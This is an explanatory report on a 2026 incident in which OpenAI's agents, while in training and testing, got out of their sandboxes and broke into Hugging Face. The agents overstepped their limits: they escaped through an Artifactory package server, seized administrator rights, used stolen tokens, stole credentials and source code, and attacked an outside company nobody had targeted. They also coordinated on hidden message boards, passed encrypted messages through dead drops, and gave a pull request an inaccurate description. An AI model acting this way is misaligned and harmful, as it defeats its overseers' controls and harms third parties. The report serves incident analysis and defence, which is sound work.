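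Wang and colleagues warn that some of the flaws may not allow an attack, and they do not have a working solution for every task. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports their private estimate that 60 to 70% of the tasks were possible with the defences off. If that is right, roughly 270 to 360 tasks had no solution of the intended kind, and these affected how OpenAI's agents behaved in July. The estimate also makes the scores more impressive, since Mythos Preview solved 17% of all tasks but about 27% of those that were probably possible.

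Mythos Preview would have scored higher with more time. When the limit was six hours per task, it was still solving new tasks well after the second hour, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 solved almost no new ones after the first 30 minutes.

The published scores come from models whose usual safeguards OpenAI and Anthropic had turned off for approved research. With OpenAI's standard filters on, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards an attack on any task. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks even without the filters. An ordinary customer could therefore do much less with these models than their developers could in an internal test.

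### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but gave access only to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme with up to $100 million in usage credits for finding and fixing flaws in important software. The model had found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser, as CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* reports.

In June, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence on how well AI models find flaws and how well they turn them into attacks, two skills that people often confuse. To measure the second, it combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. The estimate is very uncertain, with a range of three to 13 months, but even three months would be a real jump. GPT-5.5 was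 two to three months ahead of the trend. Some people had thought the two models equal, partly because they had looked at tests of an earlier version of Mythos Preview.

Epoch was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. Reports of serious flaws from 21 organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing also funded a lot of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Its clearer advantage was that it raised fewer false alarms overall and better judged which flaws were serious, because it could often test a suspected flaw by building an attack.

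An intrusion also requires moving through a network, which neither skill covers. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found a significant improvement in simulated attacks with many steps. In one simulated network, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported in May that early users still needed people to direct the models and check their results. These users were securing real software, where a person has to decide which findings matter. In a test with a flag, the agent has a clear goal and can tell when it has succeeded, so it can continue for hours without asking anyone.

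### Three degrees of human direction

Attacks that involve AI differ most in who chooses the target and who chooses the steps.

| Case | Who chooses the target | Who chooses the steps | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI as a tool | A person | A person, with advice or code from AI | An intruder asks a chatbot to repair a script |
| AI directed by a person | A person | Mostly the agent, sometimes with human approval | The 2025 espionage campaign; JADEPUFFER |
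| AI with no person directing the attack | The agent | The agent | The July intrusion |

The Mexican breaches fall between AI as a tool and AI directed by a person, because the intruder kept returning to the conversation but let Claude carry out long stretches of the work. At least the last two minutes of the May intrusion count as AI directed by a person.

A person can still direct an attack in which an AI agent carries out every step. Sysdig's term "agentic threat actor" covers any operator whose agent chooses and carries out the steps, even if the operator picked the victim. If JADEPUFFER's agent had done everything without help, a criminal would still have sent it to get the ransom. Claude came closer to an undirected attack when it picked the Monterrey control systems as a target itself, but it did so inside a network that a person had told it to explore.

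In July, by contrast, nobody at OpenAI had chosen Hugging Face as a target or asked for an attack on any outside company.

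## How test agents at OpenAI reached the internet, May to 9 July 2026

The agents that attacked Hugging Face started in sandboxes with no direct connection to the internet. They got out through a server that OpenAI had given them to use. Agents had been trying to get out the same way since May, and the first attempt came during a task unrelated to hacking.

### The test environment

OpenAI ran each agent in its own container, which was supposed to be isolated from the others. OpenAI reports that an agent could run commands and Python programs and install software inside its container, while separate controls determined what it could reach over the network. Training and testing used the same system, and the network rules varied by task. Some agents had no web access, while others could read web pages through WebCache, a centrally controlled service that fetched pages for them.

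Agents often need to install software packages, which normally come from public websites. To keep containers from contacting those sites, OpenAI ran its own package repository, a server running JFrog's Artifactory. When a user requests a package that Artifactory doesn't have, it fetches the package from the public site, passes it on and keeps a copy. Many large companies do the same, which reduces their systems' contact with the internet.

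But the agents all shared this server. Many of them logged in with the same credential, which let them write files as well as read them, so one agent could leave a file for another to find. Even when an agent only installed packages, agents in other sandboxes could look in the cache and see what it had fetched. Artifactory doesn't hide one user's activity from another, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

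The server also gave agents an indirect way to reach the internet. They could not contact websites themselves, but they could send requests to Artifactory, which could. If Artifactory did not check a request carefully enough, it might fetch something other than a package. Engineers call this weakness server-side request forgery, because someone gets a server to make a request that they could not make themselves. Blocking the container's own connections does not prevent this, because Artifactory makes the outside request and has permission to do so.

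### Blocked tasks and the first notes

OpenAI dates the earliest known file that agents wrote to Artifactory to 20 April 2026 but says little else about it. Its detailed account begins on 8 May, when an agent was working on a spreadsheet task that referred to files on Google Drive. The agent could not open the files because it had no internet access, though OpenAI had not intended to set an impossible task. The agent kept looking for a solution and eventually tried server-side request forgery on Artifactory, one of the few tools it had. The attempt failed but left a file on the server.

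On 12 May another agent needed a protein database file that was missing from its task. It reasoned that an agent in a different environment might have the file, and left a note on Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents exploring the server found notes of this kind and began adding their own, and the notes grew into a message board. The credential from OpenAI already let the agents write files, so they didn't need to exploit a software flaw.

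Both agents were in training, which makes these events more serious than if they had happened in a test. A model in training gets a reward for completing a task, so a workaround that succeeds makes the model more likely to try similar ones later. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, noticed that OpenAI's researchers spoke of a training run and a reward signal when they presented the incident at Black Hat, a security conference, and OpenAI's later report confirms that the agents were in training. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), however, describes the early runs as testing.

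In *Deviant Machines*, Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) compare such cases to a theory from criminology. When people are under pressure to reach a goal and cannot do so legitimately, some use other means if they are available. Lemieux and Abouzeid claim only that the events fit the pattern the theory describes, and the comparison can't show why a model acted as it did. But it suggests removing the other means, which is more realistic than making every task solvable. OpenAI says the scale of its training makes it hard to ensure that every task can be solved as intended, so some agents will always have no legitimate way to reach their goal.

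### The hub's part in May

Hugging Face first became involved on 13 May, when an agent from the same training experiment needed the missing protein file. The experiment had web access through WebCache, so the agent searched public sites, but it did not find the file. It then reasoned that the exercise might have come from Hugging Face, and looked for the file there using a token that a Hugging Face user had already exposed publicly.

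On 26 May agents reached the internet in two ways. At 18:24 UTC, agents first succeeded in using server-side request forgery through Artifactory, relying partly on information from the message board. Less than an hour and a half later, agents with access to WebCache began sending requests to Hugging Face in search of a particular file. They had found six publicly exposed user tokens, and at 20:04 they used one to write to a repository. At 20:49 they set up a Hugging Face Space that fetched web pages for them, and five minutes later they used it to search Google for the file's identifier. They then set up a second relay from another user's account and requested access to two restricted benchmark datasets.

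The Space gave the agents a route to the internet, much as Artifactory did. WebCache let them reach Hugging Face, where anyone with a suitable token can run a program, and that program had its own internet connection. A company that lets its machines contact a model hub may therefore also be giving them access to the rest of the internet.

These relays came from an unrelated research project, and OpenAI has found no evidence connecting them to the July intrusion. But they showed that agents would use strangers' tokens to write to the hub, six weeks before other agents did so on a larger scale. Around the same time, a team inside OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and noticed forbidden internet access, but OpenAI's report mentions no action in response.

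### Administrator access and the alert of 27 June

On 11 June, according to Willison's timeline, OpenAI began training a new "highly persistent" model. It had access to Artifactory and could read messages earlier agents had left there. This appears to be the internal research model that drove most of the July intrusion. Axios, reporting on the same presentation, says testing of that model began on 7 May, but the June date fits better with OpenAI's statement that the board and the indirect internet access already existed when the model was training.

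On 12 June, agents used Artifactory to reach an internal service for the first time. On 17 June, two agents exchanged messages on a second Artifactory server. By the morning of 26 June, agents were using the message board to teach each other server-side request forgery.

That evening, agents taking the ExploitGym test gained administrator rights over Artifactory. Artifactory failed to verify a cryptographic signature, which proves that a token is genuine, so an ordinary user could obtain a valid administrator token. The agents already had ordinary access through the shared credential. Within about 20 minutes they had created two administrator accounts. They also installed plugins, small programs that extend Artifactory, which let them run commands on the server from 29 June.

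On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to a port sweep, a systematic search for services running on other machines. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that the evaluation did not need to stop.

The responders' decision is easier to understand because the agents were supposed to be hacking. A port sweep in a company's ordinary network suggests an intruder, but in a hacking test it may look like part of the test. However, ExploitGym assigns each agent a particular program to attack, and neither OpenAI's package repository nor other agents were part of the exercise. The responders apparently did not discover that the agents had gained administrator rights the previous evening, but they had found enough to know that the sandboxes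 were no longer keeping agents apart. OpenAI now accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

### The outage, the rebuild and the restart

The agents' activity eventually overloaded Artifactory, which stopped working late on 4 July. An alert followed on 5 July, and this time responders found an unauthorised account, plugins that could run commands, and changes to the server's settings. They concluded that someone had taken over the server with administrator rights. OpenAI took it offline, kept its storage for investigation and revoked the agents' credentials.

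A rebuilt server was online by 01:16 UTC on 6 July, less than six hours after responders opened the incident. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new research tasks, blocked the vulnerable routes for obtaining tokens and limited the kinds of requests agents could send. It also reported the flaw to JFrog. Later that day the new server rejected three attempts to reach outside addresses.

OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations on 7 July because, Axios reports, it believed it had fixed the problem. It had closed the route to administrator rights that it knew about, but the rebuilt server still connected the sandboxes to one another and could still contact the internet.

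OpenAI says that the leaders in charge of detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board at this point or understand why communication between agents mattered. Responders had identified the board on 27 June, but the information had not reached those leaders. Axios reports that OpenAI cleared the board in early July. Both accounts can be true, because replacing the server would have removed the messages whether or not anyone understood what they were.

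### The new message board and the way out

The fix lasted less than two days. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents used Artifactory to reach the public bug tracker of Chromium, the open-source project behind the Chrome browser. Many ExploitGym tasks concern the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, so the tracker was a natural place to look for help.

An agent posted the first message on a new board at 16:01. Agents had written messages inside files on the old board, but now they put them in the names of folders in Artifactory's cache. According to Wijk and colleagues, this took only the minimal permissions needed to install packages. Removing the shared credential therefore had not stopped the agents from communicating, and OpenAI could not have withdrawn the remaining permissions without also stopping them from installing software.

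Wijk and colleagues date the main board to the evening of 8 July, when an agent with an impossible task asked for help. They also mention a less important board from about five hours earlier, which is probably the one in OpenAI's 16:01 entry. Within a few hours of the main board's first message, more than 50 agents had joined and sent over a thousand messages.

There are two explanations for how quickly the agents replaced the board. OpenAI attributes it to training. Its internal research model had trained while the earlier board was in use, and a later review of training records found that models had learned to communicate through improvised channels. If so, deleting the old messages could not have removed the habit, because the model had already learned it. Wijk and colleagues give a simpler explanation, that agents searching Artifactory for ways to cheat noticed other agents' downloads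 and realised they were not alone. Both explanations are probably true. OpenAI has better evidence on training, which was outside the scope of METR's investigation, but a capable model without this training might also have noticed the other agents.

On 9 July, an agent gained full control of the virtual machine that contained its sandbox, and later another agent independently did the same. When the second agent tried to connect to the internet directly, OpenAI's network controls blocked it, so it got out through Artifactory instead. The controls on direct traffic worked even against an agent that controlled its whole machine. The sandbox was weak because they did not cover what a permitted server could do on the agent's behalf. By that morning, other agents were using Artifactory on a large scale to relay requests to outside addresses of their choice.

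### The flaws in Artifactory and JFrog's fixes

The agents relied on both software flaws and the way OpenAI had set up the server.

| Date | What agents gained | Type of weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Notes to other agents | Shared credential that allowed writing |
| 26 May | Internet access | Server-side request forgery |
| 26 June | Administrator rights over Artifactory | Failure to verify a signature |
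| 8 July | A new message board | No separation between users of the cache |
| 8 and 9 July | Internet access after the rebuild | Server-side request forgery |

A patch can fix a flaw that allows forged requests or a faulty signature check, but it can't do much about a shared credential or a cache where all users can see one another's activity.

On 27 July JFrog published 13 security advisories for Artifactory, eight rated high and five medium. Version 7.161.15, released the same day, fixed nine of the flaws. Lower-numbered versions fixed the other four, including the signature flaw. Four of the 13 were server-side request forgery flaws, all rated medium.

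Those ratings understate the danger to OpenAI. A server that can be made to fetch the wrong page is a moderate problem in most companies, where users can already browse the web. It is much worse when the server is supposed to keep an AI agent off the internet. JFrog's *Artifactory Self-Managed Releases* also warns that several of the flaws together could allow a critical attack if the owner permits anonymous access, which is off by default. OpenAI's rebuilt server may have allowed anonymous access, since on 9 July agents obtained anonymous tokens valid for a year.

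JFrog published another 25 advisories on 12 August. One covered a path traversal flaw, which lets a user write outside the folder they are allowed to use. Starting on 9 July, an agent had used this flaw to replace a trusted test image (a packaged copy of the software for a test) in Artifactory's cache. OpenAI found no evidence that any of its systems ran the replacement. On 28 August JFrog disclosed a critical flaw that could give administrator rights to anyone who could reach the server over the network, even without an account.

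JFrog published 43 Artifactory advisories between 27 July and 28 August, compared with 20 listed for the period from December 2021 to January 2026. The agents did not necessarily discover or use all of these flaws. Much of the increase probably came from people searching the program more closely after the incident. JFrog also made some features safer, and since 5 September Artifactory has by default blocked the installation of plugins sent over the network.

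JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) argues that the speed of repair is now the most important factor in security. It says OpenAI was running a fully patched system less than two days after "the first security event", but does not specify which event. Agents first succeeded in exploiting Artifactory on 26 May, well before anyone reported a flaw to JFrog. If JFrog is counting from the outage in July, the patched system still had flaws that let agents out again on 8 July. JFrog also has an interest in presenting the incident as a success for fast repairs.

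JFrog's other lesson is better supported. The company warns that agents can use a leftover upload credential as shared memory, and advises companies to assume that agents will find and use any resource they can reach. After discovering the July intrusion, OpenAI removed Artifactory from the research environment.

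## The intrusion into Hugging Face, 9 to 13 July 2026

Artifactory gave the agents only a clumsy way onto the internet, and Hugging Face blocked some of them as bots because their requests came from an OpenAI server. To attack the hub, they needed a computer outside OpenAI where they could run programs and send any request.

### The outside launch point

They found one at Modal, a company that rents out computing power. A customer was running an application there for CyberGym, a benchmark that shares many tasks with ExploitGym. The application let people run code without logging in. Bubna, Modal's technology chief, told Fortune (2026) that anyone on the internet could have run code in the customer's sandboxes. The agents did not break the isolation of Modal's own platform.

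At 03:32 UTC on 9 July, agents used the message board to share instructions for exploiting the application. At first they could run only one command per submission. By 20:16, according to OpenAI, two agents had an interactive session with root (full administrator) rights, though only inside the customer's container.

The container could connect to the rest of the internet, and the agents used it as their base for the whole intrusion. From there they could run scripts, log in to other services with stolen credentials and collect the results. A login page would have kept them out, and even without one, blocking outgoing connections would have made the container much less useful to them.

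The agents also needed somewhere to keep files, and on the evening of 9 July they began using an account at a service for storing packaged software, which OpenAI calls only Organization 1. The account's owner had exposed the login details, and an agent found them in a public archive of pasted text. In its first public statement and later updates, OpenAI (2026) counted four outside accounts, each on a different service, that the agents entered with exposed credentials during the incident. The agents used one as a relay and another for storage. They only read data in the other two, which did not help them attack Hugging Face.

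### Tokens in a public dataset

On the morning of 9 July, the agent that had started the main message board found a Hugging Face dataset of another AI model's attempts at CyberGym. The dataset's owner approved each access request by hand, so the agent asked the other agents whether any of them had Hugging Face credentials.

At 09:41 on 10 July, an agent posted the 14 user tokens it had found in a public dataset on the hub. Wijk and colleagues, who traced the same event through the agents' transcripts, mention only two working credentials. The agent may have tested two before the rest. The difference hardly matters because one token with write permission was enough for what followed.

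Somebody had published the tokens by mistake in a dataset on Hugging Face's own site, so finding them took no hacking. Hugging Face had improved its search for leaked tokens after the 2024 theft of Spaces secrets, but it had not cancelled these, so they still worked.

The tokens gave the agents only the rights of ordinary users. The agents spent the rest of the day asking for access to restricted datasets and trying to register accounts. A few dataset owners approved their requests and others did not reply. OpenAI has found no case in which an agent created an account. But an ordinary user can publish a dataset, which Hugging Face's own servers will then open.

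### A dataset that made a worker return its own files

The agent that had found the tokens also found the first flaw in the dataset workers. At 03:12 on 11 July, it prepared a file in HDF5, a scientific data format. The file pointed to a worker's start-up settings instead of containing values.

The agent uploaded the file at 04:35. Three minutes later it requested the first rows, as the preview page does for any visitor. A worker opened the file, followed the pointer and returned its own settings as if they were data. Those settings included credentials for Hugging Face's production systems and its cloud services, and by 05:04 the credentials were on the message board. The same flaw let the agents read the worker's source code, so they could study how it handled other kinds of dataset.

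Hugging Face checked where datasets could send a worker, but the check covered only remote addresses, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the IT company noze's summary of Hugging Face's own reconstruction. The developers had evidently considered a dataset that would direct the worker to a hostile website, but not one that pointed at the worker's own disk.

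The second weakness was that the worker's settings contained credentials, one of which let its holder read private datasets. An agent running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI also offers to the public, took that credential from the message board and used it to read ten rows of a protected dataset for evaluating models. Wijk and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.6 Sol ran about 5% of the agents in the attack and the internal research model about 95%.

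In its first disclosure, on 16 July, Hugging Face said that both flaws the agents used allowed code to run. Elastic points out that Hugging Face reclassified the first flaw in its later timeline as one that exposed local files. OpenAI agrees that no command ran when the agents used that flaw. This matters in practice because a scanner that looks for malicious code would have found none in the file.

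Later that day, an agent discovered another flaw involving HDF5. The flaw made a worker read past the end of the data it was supposed to return and leak some of the neighbouring contents of its memory. It exposed only a small amount, and Hugging Face leaves this flaw out of its summary of how the agents got in.

### A template that ran code

The file-reading flaw let the agents see what was on a worker but not control it. To gain control, they used a second type of dataset file, which lists where a program can find each piece of data inside other files. These lists can be long and repetitive, so the format allows templates in place of written-out entries. Hugging Face's loader evaluated the templates with Jinja2 without using its restricted mode, so a template could run code.

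On 11 July, one agent confirmed that a template could make a worker run a command, but did not run the command. At 16:07, an agent used this method to run its own code inside Hugging Face's production cluster, less than 12 hours after the first worker had returned its settings. Wijk and colleagues identify this agent as JAN183411, which became one of the main coordinators of the attack.

Controlling more workers took little extra effort. They all used the same loader and took jobs from the same queue, so a dataset that worked on one would probably work on the others. The agents had results from several workers by 17:58, and eventually from 41.

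### Public datasets as the command channel

The agents now had code running on the workers but no direct network connection to them from the Modal container, so they exchanged messages through the hub.

An agent used the template flaw to install a small control program on the workers. Every five seconds, the program downloaded a file from a public Hugging Face dataset. It carried out any new instructions in the file and uploaded the results to the same dataset. When it first started on a worker, it also uploaded a description of the machine, temporary cloud credentials and a limited set of results from the hub's database.

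Security engineers call such a place a dead drop, after the hiding places where spies leave messages. It suited a large group of agents because an agent could get the results without contacting a worker. On the evening of 11 July, an agent working on a different task read four result files that other agents' programs had uploaded.

In Hugging Face's reconstruction, as noze summarises it, the datasets played a smaller part and the main channel was a request-capture service. Such a service gives a developer a temporary web address and records everything sent to it, to help find bugs. The agents used more than a hundred of these addresses, each only once. They kept further programs on paste sites and hid compressed data in the version histories of datasets. When a worker could not reach an outside site, they sent its traffic through a public Space that fetched pages for anyone. The two accounts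 are compatible, since different agents could have used different routes.

None of these sites would have looked suspicious in a list of connections. Workers fetch datasets from the hub as part of their job, so a firewall has to allow it. Hugging Face's own programs also write to dataset repositories. Many companies block addresses that criminals are known to use, but that does not help when the address belongs to the company itself or to a reputable developer tool.

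Inspecting the contents of the messages would not have helped much either, because the agents compressed and encrypted them. A simple search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the stolen secrets that investigators found once they had reproduced the encryption key. The timing was more conspicuous. Requesting the same small file every five seconds is unusual for a worker that converts datasets, and monitoring for such regular contact might have caught it.

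Agents copied secrets from the cluster into public repositories for other agents to collect. They encrypted these too, but anyone who found the files could have downloaded them.

### From a worker to a whole machine

The workers could also request the temporary credentials that Amazon's cloud gives each server. Wiz's researchers had exploited the same weakness in another Hugging Face service in 2024, and Hugging Face said it had fixed the problems they reported. The dataset workers either never got that protection or lost it later. According to noze, Hugging Face blocked access to these credentials for every program in the cluster only after the July intrusion.

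With these credentials, an agent could present itself to Kubernetes as a node, one of the machines in the cluster. Kubernetes gives a node limited rights, which hindered some agents. A GPT-5.6 Sol agent could read information about its own machine and the worker on it, but Kubernetes refused its requests for wider lists or for the cluster's secrets.

An agent running the internal research model found a way around the limit. A node can request identity tokens for programs it hosts, and one of these programs had privileged access to the machine underneath. The agent took over that program and so gained root access to the node.

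Hugging Face reports that an agent took a similar step at 19:53 on 11 July, starting a new program with the machine's entire disk attached. The agents then spread to eleven nodes using programs that restarted automatically if they stopped.

### The shared connector

Hugging Face manages access to its many clusters with a separate tool. The tool used a shared connector, an account that could reach several clusters. The connector's credential was stored where a compromised worker's own account could read it.

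The connector's account should have had limited rights, but a setup mistake had put it in a built-in Kubernetes group whose members can do anything in a cluster. At 22:43 on 11 July, according to Hugging Face, this one stolen secret gave the agents full administrator rights over several internal clusters, about six and a half hours after they ran their first command on a worker.

noze considers this faulty setting worth more to the agents than all the zero-days in the chain. That is a fair judgement of this stage, though without the two loader flaws they could not have read the secret. A correctly configured connector would have left the agents with the machines they had already taken over and whatever other credentials those machines held. They would probably have kept looking, but in a much smaller part of the company.

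OpenAI describes the access more cautiously, saying that the agents used the connector to list about 54 clusters or other destinations and to inventory one cluster, which they could read but not change by this route. Early on 12 July, however, agents started a privileged program in a connected cluster, with access to the host machine's files and network. Another agent started a program in a second connected cluster. By then the agents could clearly change Hugging Face's systems as well as read them.

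### Forged identity tokens

Kubernetes uses objects called secrets to store passwords and keys for the programs it runs. On 11 and 12 July, the agents collected secrets from several clusters and from workers in four cloud regions, obtaining credentials for production databases, cloud accounts, the staff messaging service and dozens of outside services. They tested some immediately, and by the afternoon of 12 July they had confirmed that two kinds of messaging token worked.

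Hugging Face's internal services authenticate one another with short-lived signed tokens. The agents found the key used to sign these tokens, which was more useful than an ordinary password because it let them create their own.

Unlike Artifactory in June, Hugging Face's services checked token signatures properly, but the agents had the signing key, so their tokens carried genuine signatures. Making tokens expire quickly is normally a good defence against theft, but it did not help here because the agents could issue a new token whenever they needed one. The underlying mistake was to keep the signing key among secrets that a compromised program could read.

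At 09:50 on 12 July, agents confirmed that a forged token worked on Hugging Face's internal storage service. They used one to download a private 731-megabyte CyberGym file from a user's account to the Modal container. By 17:28 they had copied the file into OpenAI's test environment through Artifactory. They also took a private 16-megabyte CyberGym archive, encrypted it, and uploaded it in five parts to a public dataset.

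### The company VPN and the source code

To reach the code for Hugging Face's own products, a user needed a credential for the private repositories and a connection from inside the company's virtual private network (VPN), which links approved devices as though they were in one office. The agents found a key for the repositories among the cluster's secrets at 19:32 on 11 July. At 20:18, in the same cluster, they found a key for adding devices to the VPN.

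The two layers were therefore less independent than they looked, because anyone who could read the cluster's secrets could get both the repository key and the VPN key. A thief with only the repository key would have needed another way into the network. The VPN key was meant for automated build systems, which have to join the network without a person approving each one.

An agent added a compromised Hugging Face machine to the VPN on the evening of 11 July. The next evening, agents added the Modal container too. From there, they could try to contact 181 company devices over the network. This is not the number of devices they broke into.

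At 00:50 on 13 July, agents downloaded four private code repositories through the VPN. They also copied encrypted data and the complete change history of one of the repositories. Later that day, an agent modified a private repository and opened a draft pull request, a proposal to change a program's code. Opening it started Hugging Face's automated tests, which the agent had arranged to send a signal to an outside address. The signal showed that the agent could run code in the system that builds and checks Hugging Face's software. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agent gave the change a harmless-sounding but inaccurate description.

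An attacker with that access could have tried to add harmful code to software that other people install. The pull request never became part of any release, and its branch no longer exists.

Agents were attacking OpenAI's own Artifactory again the same morning. Artifactory rebuilt objects from an uploaded software package before checking that they were safe, a flaw similar to the old problem with pickle files. At 08:46 the agents used this flaw to run code on the server, stole its signing key and forged an administrator token.

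At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that Wijk and colleagues identified as the most important coordinators. The investigators could not establish why, but they suspect that some outside process ended them. The remaining agents, far fewer than before, stole the source code. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July, and the last action it recovered was at 14:14.

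### Where the accounts differ

Hugging Face and OpenAI agree on the route the agents took but disagree on some times and counts. The times in the Hugging Face column come from noze's summary.

| Event | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Agents run commands as root in the Modal container | 9 July, 04:01 | First code at 08:30, first root access at 11:34 |
| Machines in the cluster under the agents' control | Eleven nodes | Root on "at least one" node |
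| Use of the shared connector | 11 July, 22:43; full rights over several clusters | Around midnight; read-only inventory of one cluster |
| First device added to the VPN | 11 July, 21:23; a Hugging Face machine | 12 July, 22:59; the Modal container |
| Main command channel | Request-capture service | Public dataset |
| Changes to source code | No unauthorised commits or branches found | A modified branch and a draft pull request, neither merged |

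Some of these differences come from what each company could see. According to Hugging Face's summary, which Schneier on Security reproduces, the company retrieved some of the agents' logs from the launch point while stopping the intrusion and compared them with its own records. OpenAI had the agents' transcripts and the traffic through its own systems, and it often gives the time when it can first confirm an event. For events in the Modal container, Hugging Face's earlier time is therefore more likely to be right.

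The count of eleven nodes is consistent with the statement that there was at least one. It is also consistent with the 41 workers, because a worker is a program and several can run on one machine. The two VPN entries probably describe separate events.

The statements about source code are harder to reconcile. noze reports both that an agent opened a pull request and that Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised commits or branches. This finding cannot mean that the agents never wrote to a repository, but it may mean that no unauthorised change remained, which would fit OpenAI's account of a deleted branch.

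Agreement between the companies is also weaker evidence than if they had worked separately, because OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's reconstruction. Wijk and colleagues had independent access to the agents' transcripts, but assessing the extent of the damage was not part of their assignment, and they relied on the two companies for some technical details of the break-in. They can confirm much of what the agents tried and reported to one another, but not that Hugging Face's list of affected systems is complete.

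### What the agents took

The agents ran code on 41 production workers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found that they had accessed five customer datasets, whose names and files suggest a connection to ExploitGym or CyberGym. The only other customer records the agents read were technical data about searches on the dataset server.

Five is a small number for intruders who had administrator rights over clusters and could forge tokens for the storage service. This suggests the agents were looking for particular material and had little interest in other customers' data. At least some of that material was certainly linked to the benchmarks, since OpenAI identifies both the 731-megabyte file and the 16-megabyte archive as CyberGym material.

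OpenAI also describes agents reading individual rows of private datasets, including the ten rows from the evaluation dataset. Another GPT-5.6 Sol agent copied a few private rows into a public dataset. These rows may belong to the five datasets on Hugging Face's list. If they do not, the list omits at least one dataset, but probably not many.

The credentials were a larger loss than the customer data. They covered databases, cloud accounts, staff messages, the VPN and the code repositories, and the agents could have used each of them to enter further systems if they had continued. Hugging Face could cancel the credentials, but it could not take back the source code, which a person or an agent can search for new flaws long after the passwords have changed.

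### What the agents left unaltered, and how Hugging Face checked

Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had tampered with its users' public models, datasets or Spaces. This finding must refer only to material that other people had published, because the agents uploaded many datasets themselves and used at least one public repository to store stolen data.

The best evidence concerns the software that Hugging Face publishes. The company compared its packages and container images with their expected digests. A digest is a short string calculated from a file's contents, and it changes if even one character of the file changes. All the digests matched, so the published files were the ones the company had meant to release. This comparison would miss harmful code added before the company calculated the digests, so the review of the source repositories also mattered.

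Hugging Face concluded that the agents had read from the internal database behind the dataset viewer but never written to it. The company also examined network flow logs, which record how much data passes between machines, and ruled out a bulk copy. Such logs are good for detecting the copying of an entire database, but a few hundred rows would be easy to miss among the workers' normal traffic.

Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* calls these "bounded findings". An intruder may have had permission to change packages even if no altered package went out, and some data may have left even if the logs show no bulk transfer. In July, the agents did have write access to source code but did not use it to alter a release, and they took private files without copying the whole database.

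## Detection, investigation and attribution, July and August 2026

Hugging Face's monitoring tools detected the agents while they were still inside its systems, but the warning did not reach the on-call engineers in time to stop most of the damage. The first worker returned its settings early on Saturday 11 July, and the agents' last recorded action was on the afternoon of Monday 13 July, almost 58 hours later.

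### The alert that woke nobody

A large company collects security records from many sources. For example, one tool monitors what running programs do, and another gathers logs from across the company so that engineers can search them together. Most of the resulting alarms are harmless, so Hugging Face used a language model to sort through them. In its disclosure of 16 July, Hugging Face credited this system with discovering the break-in by connecting several signals.

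ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026), a detailed summary of Hugging Face's later timeline, adds that the system then misjudged how serious the attack was and did not page the on-call team. Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* describes the same failure. noze instead reads the timeline as showing that nothing connected the signals during the attack. The first account, in which the system connected the signals but paged no one, is more likely because it fits the company's own disclosure. If so, the remedy is to change the rules for paging staff rather than to improve the analysis of signals.

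Those rules are hard to set. Rob Lee, who helped write the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), explains in a commentary for the training institute SANS that the agents' early probing produced only signals that were each too weak to pass on to a person. Hugging Face could lower the threshold for alerts, but on such a busy site this would also produce more false alarms.

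The agents were also busiest on the Saturday, when they took 7,677 of the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face recovered, compared with 1,135 the day before, according to noze. Hugging Face says it has since improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes "any day of the week", which suggests that weekend cover was part of the problem.

ZenML says the missed page delayed the response but does not say by how much, so it is hard to tell what an earlier response would have prevented. By late Saturday evening, the agents already had administrator rights over several clusters. But they did not download the private source code until the first hour of Monday, so cutting off their access at any time on Sunday would have prevented that loss.

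### Cutting off access and rebuilding

Once Hugging Face's security team took over, it traced the break-in to the program that evaluated templates in datasets' settings. The team shut that program down, which stopped the agents from taking over more workers in the same way. The agents already held stolen credentials and had control programs running on several machines, so the team also cut off their access to the internal network. With Modal's help, Hugging Face also had the exposed application there shut down, which removed the agents' outside base.

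The company then had to assume that the agents could still use what they had stolen, as could anyone who had found the material they left in public places. By 16 July it had replaced the credentials it knew were affected and had started replacing others as a precaution. It eventually replaced all of them, including those for clusters the agents had not directly accessed. Replacing the key for signing identity tokens was especially urgent, because cancelling individual tokens would have achieved little while the key remained valid.

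iTnews' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack mixed technical brilliance with incoherent noise* reports, citing the Cloud Security Alliance's post-mortem, that Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies of its software. This took longer than expected because the agents had left code from their hacking test around the network. The code was harmless but closely resembled a rootkit, a program that hides an intruder's presence on a machine. Whenever responders could not tell the difference, they rebuilt the system. The rebuilt third therefore includes systems that Hugging Face could not confirm were clean, and the agents probably controlled much less of the infrastructure.

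### Reading 17,600 actions

Rebuilding a server removes an intruder but does not show what the intruder took, so investigators had to reconstruct the attack from the logs. At one minute per action, a person would have needed about 290 hours to read all the recovered actions once.

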